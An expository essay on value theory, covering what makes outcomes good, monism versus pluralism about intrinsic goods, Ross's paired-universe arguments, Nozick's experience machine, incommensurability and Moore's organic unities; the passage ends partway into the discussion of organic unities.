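# What makes an outcome good: plural intrinsic goods, organic unities and fitting attitudes

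## What it means for an outcome to be good in itself

Axiology, or value theory, is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what is good and bad, as opposed to what is right and wrong. An outcome is a complete way things could turn out. People often rank outcomes, judging a recovery better than a relapse or peace better than war, and one of axiology's central questions is what makes such rankings correct. The answer matters most to consequentialists, who hold that an action is right when no alternative would have had better consequences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) points out that many other moral theories also give the goodness of consequences some role in determining what people ought to do.

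Suppose that in two outcomes the same people live for the same length of time and enjoy exactly the same amount of pleasure. In the first, they understand a good deal about the world and one another. In the second, they understand almost nothing, and much of their pleasure comes from false beliefs. If the first outcome is better, the reason can't be that knowledge brings extra pleasure, because both outcomes contain the same amount. Perhaps knowledge has some value of its own, or perhaps knowledge and pleasure are worth more together than apart. The outcomes may also be equally good, and we may favour the first out of habit, because knowledge is usually useful in ordinary life.

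G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped much of this debate, argued against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad. A hedonist has to prefer a world of nothing but pleasure to a world with knowledge, love and beauty in it and very slightly less pleasure. Moore found this absurd, but admitted that he could not prove it false to someone who understood the question and still accepted it. To get further, we need to distinguish several meanings of "good".

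### Simply good, good for someone, good of a kind

"It's a good thing that the forest didn't burn down" is a judgment about a situation, and it need not mean that the situation is good for anyone in particular. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, calls this kind of value, being simply good, value simpliciter. Welfare is what is good or bad for a particular person. If John is a villain, his good health is good for him, yet someone might think it a bad thing that villains thrive. Both notions differ from being good of its kind, as an umbrella or a poem can be.

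Philosophers disagree about how being good simply relates to being good for someone. Moore was puzzled by the phrase "my own good" and suggested that it could only mean that my having something is good simply. Others explain good outcomes in terms of welfare, holding that an outcome is good just when it contains more welfare than its opposite. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, kept both notions and, as Heathwood reads him, did not define either in terms of the other. The disagreement matters for the opening case because someone may think that the knowing people are better off than the ignorant ones, or that the first outcome is better even if nobody in it is better off.

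Some philosophers doubt that anything is good simpliciter. Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) argues that "good" works like "big" in "big flea", so a thing can be good only as a thing of some kind. He adds that "event" is too empty a kind to supply a standard, so it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection to Moore that whatever is good is good in some way, and never just plain good.

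Michael Zimmerman replied that value simpliciter is itself a broadly moral way of being good, so Thomson's thesis does not exclude it. "Moral" here implies only that people ought to favour the thing, so pleasure can qualify without being virtuous. The dispute about language continues. Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein revived Geach's argument in 2015, and Poppy Mankowitz answered in 2024 that "good" has a moral sense which is not relative to any kind, standard or end. Another reply is that for an outcome to be good is for it to merit favourable responses. Geach's point is convincing for cars and knives but less so for the forest, because people who call the absence of a fire good do not seem to be judging it as a member of any kind.

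### Means, ends and parts

Money has instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else. If it couldn't buy anything, it would not be worth having. On some accounts, a thing can also have instrumental value because it prevents or ends something bad, as with an aspirin that only stops a headache.

Some things are good because they lead to other good things, but this chain has to end somewhere. If someone asks why it is good to help people in need, a natural answer is that their needs are then met. If they ask what is good about that, the answer may be that it pleases the people helped. Eventually the only answer left is that it just is good. Something at the end of such a chain is good in itself, meaning that its value does not come from anything else.

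Intrinsic value is the value a thing has because of its own nature, apart from what it leads to. Pleasure is the standard example. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that the two may differ. Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. It may be worth keeping for its own sake, though an identical pen from the same shop would not be. If so, its final value depends on its relations to other things. Many writers use "intrinsic" for both kinds of value, and the distinction makes little difference in most disputes about outcomes.

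Intrinsic value can be basic or derivative. A happy person's life is good for that person, and not as a means to something else, but Heathwood observes that much of its value comes from the value of things that happen in it, such as an enjoyable afternoon. The life therefore has derivative intrinsic value. The enjoyment has basic intrinsic value if nothing more elementary within it explains its value, and in that case enjoyment is a basic good. The afternoon is a part of the life rather than a means to it, because it does not bring the life about. Moore explains the difference in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. We can imagine a good thing existing without the means to it, but if we remove one of its parts, what remains is no longer the thing whose value was in question.

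In *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, Tucker (2024) holds that the things with basic intrinsic value are states of affairs, such as Lucy's being pleased or Linus's being kind. A feature such as pleasure would do the world no good if nobody ever had it. Tucker argues that adding persons to the list would lead to double counting. If Linus is intrinsically good because he is kind, then it must also be good that Linus is kind, and counting both would double the goods without any change in the world. Tucker does not deny that persons matter, but he attributes their importance to dignity, which does not come in amounts. His view suits the study of outcomes well, since an outcome is naturally thought of as one very large state of affairs.

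### Which things are good, and what makes them good

A list of goods may not explain why the things on it are good. William Frankena, a twentieth-century American moral philosopher, separated the question of which things are good as ends from the question of what makes them good. A good-maker is a feature that makes something good as an end.

A theory of what is good is monist if it has one kind of basic good, and pluralist if it has several that do not reduce to one another. The number of goods it lists does not settle which it is. Suppose two philosophers both list knowledge, friendship and athletic skill as good for people. The first says that each is good because it develops a human capacity, which makes the first theory monist. The second says that knowledge is good because it is knowledge, and likewise for the other two, which makes the second theory pluralist.

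Something can be a basic good even if it has a good-maker, a feature that explains why it is good. Derivative value comes from the value of something else, but a good-maker need not be valuable itself. Pleasure, for example, may be good because of how it feels, which is an ordinary psychological fact with no value of its own.

### The isolation test

Moore proposed testing whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing by itself, "in absolute isolation", and asking whether its existence would be good. To compare two things, we imagine a universe containing only the first and another containing only the second, and ask which would be better. Isolating a thing excludes the value of its effects. For example, a visit to the dentist seems good in ordinary life because of its effects, but would not seem good in a universe that contained only the visit.

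The test can also distinguish the value of a whole from the value of its parts. Moore thought that the awareness of a beautiful object would be very good on its own, while the object would have some value, but comparatively little, if nobody were aware of it.

The test is harder to carry out than to describe. *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are* (2023), a paper in the journal *Inquiry*, argues that ordinary people have great trouble completing a closely related test, in which they imagine a candidate without any of its good consequences and see whether anything good remains. For example, someone who tries to picture a piece of knowledge with no use, such as the exact number of pebbles on a beach, is likely either to imagine some use for it after all or to stop feeling that it is worth much.

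Another problem is deciding what else may remain when we consider a good in isolation. W. D. Ross, the Oxford philosopher, counted happiness in proportion to virtue as a good. That good cannot exist without people, their characters and their happiness, so anyone who isolates it must include other candidate goods too. In 1978 Roderick Chisholm tried to solve this problem by asking whether a state's goodness could be all the goodness in a world, without requiring the state to be all that exists there. Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee found faults in the details, and Chisholm then asked instead what attitude would be fitting towards the state when one contemplates it as such.

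The most serious weakness of the isolation test is that it assumes, as Moore did, that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties and so stays the same in every context. Schroeder (2025), in *Atomism/Holism about Value*, explains what follows if Moore was wrong. Pleasure imagined alone seems good, but pleasure in another person's suffering seems bad. If the suffering changes the value of the pleasure itself, then we can't apply a judgment about pleasure in an empty universe to pleasure in ours. The test is therefore good at exposing merely instrumental value, but much less good at showing what a thing contributes in combination with other things. It also can't resolve disagreements between people who reach opposite judgments about the isolated case.

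### Ranking outcomes and measuring them

A ranking of outcomes is defined by one relation, "at least as good as". Outcome A is better than outcome B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. They are equally good when each is at least as good as the other.

Most people assume that "at least as good as" is transitive. If A is at least as good as B, and B in turn is at least as good as C, A must also be at least as good as C. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "better than" is not transitive, and Jacob Nebel has replied. This matters because, without transitivity, A could be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Whichever of the three someone brought about, another would have been better.

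Completeness, the claim that of any two outcomes at least one is at least as good as the other, is easier to doubt. One society may have more liberty but less equality than another. If neither is better and they are not equally good, the ranking has a gap, though Ruth Chang has proposed that such outcomes may still be comparable by being "on a par".

Even a transitive and complete ranking gives only an order. Like the results of an arm-wrestling tournament, it shows who came first, second and third but not by how much, so the numbers 300, 2, 1 represent it as well as 3, 2, 1. A ratio scale, like those for mass and length, has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, so it makes sense to say that one thing has twice as much mass as another. In 1939, Ross confused ranking with measurement on a ratio scale. He called virtue and pleasure incommensurable because he could not believe that any amount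 of pleasure would counterbalance a little virtue. But putting any virtue above any pleasure ranks them, so he had grounds to deny only that they share a ratio scale.

The distinction matters because the simplest theory of how goods combine uses numbers. It is additivity, the claim that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its non-overlapping parts. With V(a) for the value of a,

V(a and b together) = V(a) + V(b), where a and b do not overlap.

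If value is additive, a pleasure worth 10 and some knowledge worth 5 are worth 15 together. A ranking alone could not support this sum. Adding 100 to every value preserves the ranking, but the parts are then worth 110 and 105, which total 215, while the whole is worth only 115. Doubling every value preserves the sum, since 20 + 10 = 30. Additivity therefore needs a zero that marks the absence of value.

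The restriction to non-overlapping parts prevents double counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a whole made of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, which total 60. The three pairs of these goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, and adding them in would give 180. The usual remedy is to add up only the basic goods.

Suppose the pleasure in each of the two outcomes is worth 10. If the knowledge in the first outcome is worth 5 by itself, additivity implies that the first is better, 15 to 10. If knowledge is worth nothing by itself, additivity implies that the two are equally good, and anyone who still thinks the first is better has to reject additivity, as Moore was willing to do.

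### A short chronology

Thomas Hurka's *Moore in the Middle* places Moore near the centre of a sequence that runs from Sidgwick in 1874 to Ross in 1939. The questions these philosophers discussed are much older, though Moore's admirers sometimes treat 1903 as the start of the subject.

- Fourth century BCE: in Plato's *Philebus*, Philebus identifies the good with pleasure and Socrates with thought, intelligence and memory. Socrates goes on to argue that pleasure is better when intelligence accompanies it.
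- 1863: John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* ranks pleasures by quality as well as amount. The better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who knows both decidedly prefers.
- 1874: Sidgwick publishes *The Methods of Ethics*, a rigorous defence of the view that pleasure is the only ultimate good.
- 1889: Franz Brentano, in *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, explains goodness through the attitudes that are fitting towards good things.
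- 1903: Moore's *Principia Ethica* treats goodness as unanalysable, defends many intrinsic goods and denies that the value of a whole must equal the sum of its parts.
- 1930: Ross's *The Right and the Good* names four goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives them as virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure, with virtue far above the rest. By 1939 Ross had come part of the way towards Brentano, holding that other people's pleasure is good because it is right to take satisfaction in it.
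- 1948: A. C. Ewing, in *The Definition of Good*, analyses goodness as fittingness to be favoured.
- 1998: T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* gives the "buck-passing" account, on which to be valuable is to have other properties that provide reasons for favourable responses.

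## One basic good or several

Moore and Ross both thought that several things are good in themselves, but that does not mean they believed in several kinds of goodness. Moore held that goodness is a single property, which love and beauty have to different degrees. On his view, good things can share this property without having much else in common, just as a ring and a painting can both be worth £500.

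### Several goods or several kinds of goodness

Heathwood distinguishes substantive pluralism, the belief that there are several basic goods, from pluralism about value properties, the view that there are several ways of being good and that they can't all be defined in terms of one. Being good for someone and being good simpliciter may be two such properties. A person can accept either kind of pluralism without the other. Sidgwick distinguished being good for someone from being good simpliciter, but thought that only pleasure was good in either way. Moore thought that many different things were good, but that they were all good in the same way.

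In 1930 Ross thought that all the goods he recognized were good in the same way. By 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, he had divided them into two kinds. He now thought that virtue and intellectual activity have a goodness of their own, which makes them worthy of admiration, while justice and other people's pleasure are good only in the sense that it is right to take satisfaction in them.

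Radical pluralists go further and give every good its own kind of value. On their view, a loving relationship has a different kind of value from a great achievement. Aristotle may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that honour, wisdom and pleasure are distinct in the very respect in which they are good. The view is attractive because it seems to explain why getting more of one good does not always make up for losing another. But love and achievement both make a life better, so they seem to share at least that kind of value.

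The labels in this literature can be confusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on pluralism reserves the name "foundational pluralism" for views without any single property of goodness or overarching value, so it classifies Moore as a foundational monist, even though he is one of the best-known defenders of the view that there are several basic goods. "Pluralism" without an adjective means the claim about basic goods, but some arguments for "pluralism" support only the radical view, if they support anything.

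Counting basic goods is also difficult. Hedonists recognise pleasures of food, music and mathematics, which seem to be three kinds of thing. A pluralist who believes in pleasure and knowledge could claim that there is only one good, namely being an instance of either pleasure or knowledge. Heathwood responds by looking again at the properties that make things good. For a hedonist, enjoying a cup of coffee is good because it is a pleasure. The fact that it is a pleasure of taste explains its goodness no more than the day of the week it happened. The pluralist also thinks it is good because it is a pleasure, not because it is "a pleasure or some knowledge".

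This test also identifies theories that are monist in name only. Someone who says well-being is the only good may be using one word for health, pleasure and a sense of achievement. Friendship is a harder case, because it is not obvious that everything we call friendship has one thing in common.

### The lists

Pluralists disagree about what the basic goods are, partly because some list what makes a life good for the person living it and others list what makes the world good.

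- Moore's list is about value simpliciter. The greatest goods on it are personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. He also gave some value to the mere existence of beautiful things and, with less confidence, to mere consciousness.
- Ross's list of 1930 is about value simpliciter too. It has virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the allotment of pleasure to the virtuous. Ross could find nothing else good in itself that was not one of these or a combination of them.
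- James Griffin's list, from *Well-Being* (1986), is about welfare. It has accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations.

Moore and Ross differ most plainly over art. Ross thought that enjoying a beautiful object combined pleasure with insight into the object, so his list of basic goods already covered it. If he was right, adding aesthetic enjoyment as a fifth good would count the same value twice. Moore could reply that the combination is worth more than the sum of its parts, which is a claim about how goods combine.

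Ross also denied that pleasure is good when it is undeserved or taken in another's misfortune. In 1939 he went further and held that a person's own pleasure is not good from that person's point of view, which is hard to believe. The encyclopedia's article on Ross observes that there seems nothing wrong with being glad of one's own happy childhood.

Other philosophers have extended the lists. Noah Lemos includes the flourishing of some living things that have no feelings, and Robert Audi includes doing the right thing. Anyone who thinks that equality makes an outcome better in itself, apart from its effects on how well off people are, also adds a basic good. Pluralism does not entail any of these additions, so each needs its own argument, usually a comparison of cases.

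### Ross's pairs of worlds

In the fifth chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross defends his list of intrinsic goods, including virtue, by comparing imaginary universes that differ in just one respect.

1. Two universes contain equal amounts of pleasure.
2. Everyone in one of them is thoroughly virtuous, and everyone in the other is highly vicious.
3. The virtuous universe is better.
4. If only pleasure were good in itself, the two universes would be equally good.
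5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good in itself.

He then imagines two universes with equal virtue, one with widespread, intense pleasure and the other with widespread, intense pain. The first is surely better, so virtue is not the only good either.

Hedonists reply that the case for virtue is unrealistic. Virtuous people usually produce more pleasure than vicious ones, so the two universes would not contain equal pleasure for long. Ross anticipated this objection. Much pain comes from natural causes, so we can suppose that the virtuous universe has far more disease, just enough to cancel the extra pleasure its people create. He still thought the virtuous universe was better. According to the encyclopedia's article on Ross, hedonists could respond that virtuous people would be more likely to find a cure, nurse the sick kindly and keep their society stable.

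This point fails as an objection to the argument, because Ross can stipulate that pleasure is equal over the whole history of both universes, cures included. But it may explain why we judge as we do. If we can't help expecting virtue to have good results, our preference for the virtuous universe may come from an expectation that we were supposed to set aside. J. J. C. Smart, a twentieth-century utilitarian, thought that people commonly mistake very reliable means for ends. Roger Crisp has suggested that believing certain things are good in themselves could be advantageous, in evolutionary terms or otherwise, even if they are not.

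An argument that discredits the judgment about virtue in this way may discredit hedonism too, since evolution presumably had some part in our thinking that pleasure is good and pain bad. A hedonist could answer that we know the goodness of pleasure more directly, by feeling it. That may be true, but it supports only the claim that pleasure is good, which Ross never denied. To show that nothing else is good, the hedonist has to explain away a great many judgments. Skelton (2024) points out in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross’s Theories of the Right and the Good* that Sidgwick, though a hedonist, granted that cultivated people regard knowledge, art and virtue as ends apart from the pleasure they give.

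Ross uses the same method for desert. He compares two imaginary universes with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Most people would think the first much better. The hedonist can again say that we are thinking of consequences, since a society in which cruelty is rewarded will soon have more of it, and Ross can again stipulate that there are no such consequences.

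The desert case, unlike the case for virtue, is a problem for some pluralists as well as for hedonists. Someone who values both virtue and pleasure, and simply adds up the amounts of each, has to call the two universes equal. Ross therefore counted the match between virtue and happiness as a further good. He was never quite comfortable with this, since he often wrote that only states of mind have value, and the match is a relation between states of mind. Sometimes he treated justice as a duty instead. But a duty would not explain the comparison, because the universe where the virtuous are happy seems better even if nobody handed out the happiness and misery in either.

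To test whether knowledge is good in itself, Ross imagines two universes equal in virtue, pleasure and desert, where people in one understand the nature and laws of the world far better than people in the other. This comparison is stricter than the one between the knowing and the ignorant people because it also excludes differences in character. Hedonists reply that understanding is nearly always useful and that satisfying our curiosity is pleasant. Ross answers doubts about trivial facts by saying that knowledge comes in grades, and that general principles are worth more than isolated facts because they explain more. This would account for our indifference to the number of pebbles on a beach.

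Knowledge may not be what makes the difference, though. By 1939 Ross had replaced it on his list with intellectual and artistic activity. We can separate the two by imagining that people in both universes inquire with equal skill and energy, but those in the first reach the truth while those in the second reach falsehoods through bad luck with the evidence. If the universes are equally good, the activity is what has value, but if the first is better, Ross was wrong to change his list. I find the second answer more natural, but less obviously right than the judgment about virtue.

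Ross's judgments do not establish pluralism, even if we accept all of them. They count against the view that pleasure is the only good and the view that virtue is, but both could still be good because of some further feature they share, such as being what a fully informed person would want. The method also depends on the assumption that when two universes differ only in virtue, the difference in their value is the value of virtue itself. That difference might instead come from the combination of virtue with the pleasure that both universes contain.

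### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a similar argument about welfare. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined a machine that could give a person convincing, pleasurable illusions for the rest of their life. Someone connected to it might think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while doing neither. The machine gives more pleasure than ordinary life, so if only pleasure is good for us, life on the machine is better for the person who lives it. Many people think it would be worse, and if they are right, hedonism about welfare is false.

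Hedonists can question why people are reluctant to connect to the machine. People may worry that it will break down, though the example rules this out, or that their families need them, though this has nothing to do with their own good. They may also be showing status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the way things are because they are that way. Connecting means giving up the life one has, so people might refuse because they are attached to that life, not because they believe reality is valuable.

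Survey experiments have tested this explanation. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking people to imagine that they had been living in a simulation and could now leave it. Many preferred to stay, whereas nearly everyone should want to leave if people cared only about contact with reality. Dan Weijers later asked about a stranger's life, to reduce participants' attachment to the existing arrangement, and found a much weaker preference for reality than in Nozick's version. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to connect to a machine, so part of the resistance seems to be to the machine itself.

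Given these results, people's refusal to connect is by itself much weaker evidence against hedonism, but the results do not show that hedonism is true. Someone who chooses to stay in a simulation may be just as attached to the life they know as someone who refuses to enter one. A pluralist can also consistently choose to stay, because pleasure can sometimes be the most important good without being the only one. If leaving means waking up in prison, contact with reality may be good but not good enough to make up for the misery.

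A better test would hold pleasure fixed, as Ross did. Suppose two people have exactly the same experiences from birth to death, but one has real friends and makes real discoveries, while the other only seems to. A hedonist has to say that these lives are equally good for them. Nobody has to give up a familiar life in this comparison, so status quo bias has less influence, and a hedonist would need some other explanation of why the deceived life seems worse.

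Monists who are not hedonists have a second reply to Nozick. Desire satisfactionists hold that our lives go better just when we get what we want. Most people want to write the novel, not just seem to write it, so the machine leaves that desire unsatisfied. This explains, without introducing a second basic good, why life on the machine is worse. Eden Lin has argued that pluralists can explain this and related cases better overall, but the reply shows that Nozick's example is a much stronger objection to hedonism than to monism.

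Pluralism is harder to defend about welfare than about value simpliciter. Peter Railton expressed a common view when he wrote that what is good for a person must be something the person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware. A list on which friendship is good for everyone, whatever they care about, conflicts with this view. Christopher Rice disagrees with Railton, holding that we judge a loving relationship good for people because the love is mutual, and not merely because they have a favourable attitude to it. No similar constraint applies to Ross's universes, since it is not strange for an outcome to be good even if some of the people in it do not care.

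### Conflict and regret

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker start from what it is like to choose between good things, whereas Ross and Nozick appeal to judgments about which things are good. Stocker imagines choosing between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Even if the beach would be very pleasant, the discussion would bring only a little understanding, and the beach is the better choice, you may still reasonably regret missing the discussion, because nothing on the beach makes up for it. Heathwood contrasts this with choosing a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one. If the large one is better, it would be silly to feel you had missed something by not having the medium one.

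Stocker argues that the beach and philosophy must offer different kinds of value, because it makes sense to regret missing one even when the other is better. If they offered only different amounts of the same value, the better option would contain everything of value in the worse one, as a large milkshake does with a small one, and nothing of value would be lost by choosing it.

Thomas Hurka replied on the monist's behalf in 1996. Suppose you can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. A hedonist will say you should give the ten. But the first person then gets nothing, and you can reasonably regret that even though pleasure is the only good involved. We want and regret losing particular good things, such as this person's pleasure or that conversation, and they can differ in many ways even if they are all good for the same reason.

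According to the encyclopedia's article on pluralism, this reply only partly succeeds. For a hedonist, it argues, pleasure is what matters morally, whoever has it. There is more pleasure than there would otherwise have been, so nothing of moral value has been lost. You may feel sorry for the person who got nothing, but Williams and Stocker were talking about a moral loss.

I think Hurka has the stronger argument. A hedonist believes that each instance of pleasure is good, including the five units that never came about, so there would have been something good about giving them. To deny that their absence is a loss, we have to suppose that hedonists value a grand total and care about people's pleasures only as contributions to it. Some hedonists may think this way, but hedonism does not require it. It is a theory of what makes things good, and we can accept it and still care about each good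 thing separately.

Another reply is that we regret having to choose rather than missing the lesser good. Any theory can agree that it would have been better to have both the beach and the philosophy. But as Heathwood observes, it would also be nice to have both milkshakes, and no one who gets the large one regrets missing the medium. Ole Martin Moen suggests that emotional attachment explains why we miss the lesser good. That fits many cases, but not that of a bystander who has no stake in the decision and still thinks something valuable was lost.

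A more basic problem is that regret gives no special support to pluralism over monism. Suppose the choice in Stocker's example were between the pleasure of lying on the beach and the pleasure of discussing philosophy. Regret seems about as reasonable as before, although pleasure is now the only good in question. As the two pleasures become more alike, regret makes less sense, until we reach the milkshake example. So regret seems to depend on how different the good things are, and hedonists can recognise different pleasures as easily as anyone else. If regret really does require different kinds of value, a hedonist can adopt different kinds too, with one for beach pleasures and another for philosophical ones. The reason to think the original example involves two goods is Ross's argument that understanding seems good apart from pleasure.

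Some philosophers have also argued for pluralism from weakness of will, in which people knowingly choose what they believe to be worse. Martha Nussbaum and David Wiggins argued that this is intelligible only if the worse option offers a different value, since nobody would knowingly take less of the same thing. Stocker, though a committed pluralist, rejected the argument. He held that a hedonist may know that one evening would be more pleasant and still be drawn to another because it is more unusual, without valuing unusualness.

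### Diminishing marginal value

We rarely want more and more of one thing, which also seems to favour pluralism. A life spent only eating doughnuts, or even only playing the piano, would seem to lack something, as we would expect if there are several goods to fit in.

Monists can often explain this by diminishing marginal value, which means that each additional amount of something tends to add less value than the one before. Suppose that your first hour at the piano gives you 10 units of pleasure, the second gives 6 and the third gives 3, while an hour of reading gives 5. If you have three hours, playing the piano throughout gives you 19 units, but two hours of playing and one of reading give you 21. A hedonist should therefore recommend variety, because it produces more pleasure. On this account, music and reading are separate sources of one value, even if they look like separate values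 when we plan an evening.

The same idea can explain why no quantity of some trivial pleasures seems to match a great one. If the first doughnut gives 10 units of pleasure and each one after it gives half as much as the last, the total approaches 20 but never reaches it. A single experience worth 20 units would therefore be better than any number of doughnuts. This depends on how fast the pleasure declines. If the second doughnut gave half as much pleasure as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much and so on, each would still add less than the one before, but the total would grow without limit.

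The explanation from diminishing marginal value works best for sources of pleasure. A hedonist can't say that pleasure itself has diminishing value, because on a simple hedonist theory equal amounts of pleasure are equally good. Monists who say that pleasure adds less and less to well-being, as some might, have made well-being their basic value and must then explain what it is. The explanation also depends on boredom, and people don't tire of everything. Someone may enjoy the tenth Johnny Cash song as much as the first and still think that a life with nothing else in it would be poor. Griffin wrote that an informed person may want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another, even if the other never loses its value. Diminishing marginal value would not explain such rankings, whether or not they are defensible.

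Complicated preferences are easier to explain on desire theories. If things are good because we want them, complicated preferences simply reflect complicated desires. You may want a hot bath more than a doughnut today and the reverse tomorrow. But people sometimes want things that are worthless or bad for them, so most desire theorists count only informed or rational desires. Griffin saw that when we ask which desires count, we tend to appeal to the merits of the things desired, and those merits may be several. A desire theory can avoid this only by defining "well informed" without relying on a list of what well-informed people ought to want.

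### Does a list explain anything?

In *Well-Being and Death* (2009), Ben Bradley argues against pluralism on the ground that a bare list of goods leaves too much unexplained. Griffin's list of five goods, for example, includes accomplishment and enjoyment but not virtue or self-respect. If nothing explains why, the list looks arbitrary. If something does, it is presumably a feature that all five goods share and that virtue and self-respect lack. But then that feature is what makes the five things good, and the theory has become monist.

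One possible reply is that the demand begs the question. If there are five basic goods, nothing further makes them all good, so a theory is not at fault for failing to identify such a thing. Patricia Marino makes a related point in a 2015 book, where she denies that an explanation is better simply because it uses fewer principles. If there are several values, the true explanation mentions several, and a simpler one that leaves some out is worse.

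Marino is right that a false explanation gains nothing by being simple. But we don't know in advance which explanation is true, and a monist can say that simplicity helps us decide. Heathwood thinks that pluralists who accept this have conceded a reason against their own view. If theories that leave less unexplained are more likely to be true, other things being equal, then this counts against pluralism, even if the judgments in its favour count for more.

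The other reply is to ask the monist, in turn, why pleasure is on the list and nothing else is. A hedonist might answer that pleasure is good because of how it feels. A pluralist can say that knowledge is good because of what it is to know something, and friendship because of what friends are to each other. These answers seem no worse than the hedonist's. Everyone has to stop explaining at some point. The pluralist leaves five basic claims unexplained and the monist leaves one, which is a smaller difference than if only the monist had an explanation.

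Bradley's argument also moves too quickly from a test for which things are basic goods to a claim about what makes them good. Perhaps wise people want every basic good for its own sake. We could then use that fact to identify the basic goods, as we can use a fever to identify who is ill, but it need not be what makes them good. Wise people might want knowledge and friendship because they recognise that each is good for its own reason. The argument supports monism only if the common feature explains why the goods are good.

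I think the argument would make it reasonable to prefer hedonism if hedonism and pluralism fitted our judgments about particular cases equally well. But hedonism fits Ross's cases less well, and it would be odd to give up the judgment that a virtuous universe is better than a vicious one just to have a shorter list of goods.

### Trading one good for another

The other main argument for monism is about choice. To choose rationally between a gain in knowledge and a gain in pleasure, it seems, we have to know which is better, and to know that, we have to measure both in terms of something they share. If they are separate basic goods, they share nothing of that kind, so pluralism would make rational choice between them impossible. But we make such choices all the time, and some of them are plainly sensible.

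Some of the appeal of this argument comes from the oddness of comparing amounts of different things. If you got some enjoyment and some understanding yesterday, it makes no sense to ask which you got more of. Heathwood compares it to asking whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. But we can ask which was worth more. Moore would say that each has a certain amount of goodness, and that we compare those amounts. Knowledge and pleasure can be separate basic goods and still share the property of being good. So even if rational choice needs a common measure, it does not need a single basic good, and the argument fails against pluralists like Moore.

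The demand for a common measure seems to threaten radical pluralists, who deny that there is one property of goodness. Williams thought they should reject this demand altogether. He called the assumption behind it "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". He pointed out that we can weigh the beauty of a building against its cost without treating beauty as a kind of economy or treating both as examples of some third thing.

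Chang made the reply more precise by separating incommensurability, the lack of a common unit, from incomparability, the lack of any comparison at all. Ross, for example, ranks virtue above any pleasure, which compares the two without a common unit. Chang's best evidence comes from lopsided cases. Understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop, though nobody could say how many licks it is worth. If knowledge and pleasure could never be compared, this judgment would make no sense.

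Lopsided cases refute the claim that different goods can never be compared, but they leave open whether every comparison is possible. Chris Kelly has argued that even radical pluralists have to accept that every comparison is possible. On Kelly's argument, an ideal judge would want anything good, and would want it more strongly the better it is. Any two desires can be compared in strength, so any two goods can be compared in value. The weak point is the assumption that desires can always be compared in this way, because someone who finds two goods hard to compare may well find the desires for them hard to compare too. Even if some comparisons fail, choice would not obviously be irrational. When neither of two outcomes is better, it may be permissible to choose either.

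Chang also offers an account of how comparisons work. Suppose a philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. One is highly original but knows little about the history of the subject. The other is slightly better on the history but has no original ideas. The department should choose the original candidate, because that candidate has more philosophical talent. Chang calls philosophical talent a covering value, a more comprehensive value that includes originality and historical sensitivity and determines how much each matters in this choice. She thinks comparisons of justice with mercy also depend on covering values, although we have no names for them.

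The example suggests that a monist would be wrong to suspect that a covering value is the one basic good because it settles every comparison. People are philosophically talented because they are original, clear and well informed, so talent depends on these more specific values. If that pattern holds generally, there can be a common standard for comparing basic goods that is no more basic than they are. Whether it does hold generally is harder to say. We are confident about the two candidates because we know roughly what philosophical talent is. When we compare justice with mercy, it is much less clear what the covering value is, and we do not learn how to apply it by being told that it has no name.

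Monists can also account for the variety of good things by treating pleasure as a general kind with many species, some better than others. The pleasure of finishing a life's work may then be worth more than an equal amount of pleasure from ice cream, though both are good because they are pleasures. This makes regret easier to explain while keeping to one basic good. But it also brings back the problem that monism was supposed to solve, since we now have to weigh the quality of a pleasure against its quantity, and it is no easier to see what the common measure would be. The view is still a form of hedonism if one pleasure is better than another because of how it feels. But if the pleasure of finishing a life's work is better because the person really did finish it, then achievement contributes value of its own, and the monist has let in a second good.

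## Wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts

An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, finds aesthetic cases like this especially convincing examples of wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values. If outcomes are like paintings in this respect, we could know how good each part of an outcome would be by itself and still not know how good the outcome is.

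### Moore's principle

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore warns against assuming that a whole has the same value as the sum of its parts. He goes further in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, where he writes that the value of a whole is neither identical with nor proportional to that sum. The warning is safer because it allows for some wholes whose value equals the sum of their parts. Moore called wholes whose value differs from that sum organic unities.

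He was certain that two good things, or a good thing and an indifferent one, can form a whole far better than the sum of its parts, and that two bad things can form a whole much worse than that sum. It also seemed to him that a whole made entirely of indifferent things might be very valuable. He was more doubtful about whether adding something bad could improve a good whole, or whether two bad things could form a good one, but he left both possibilities open.

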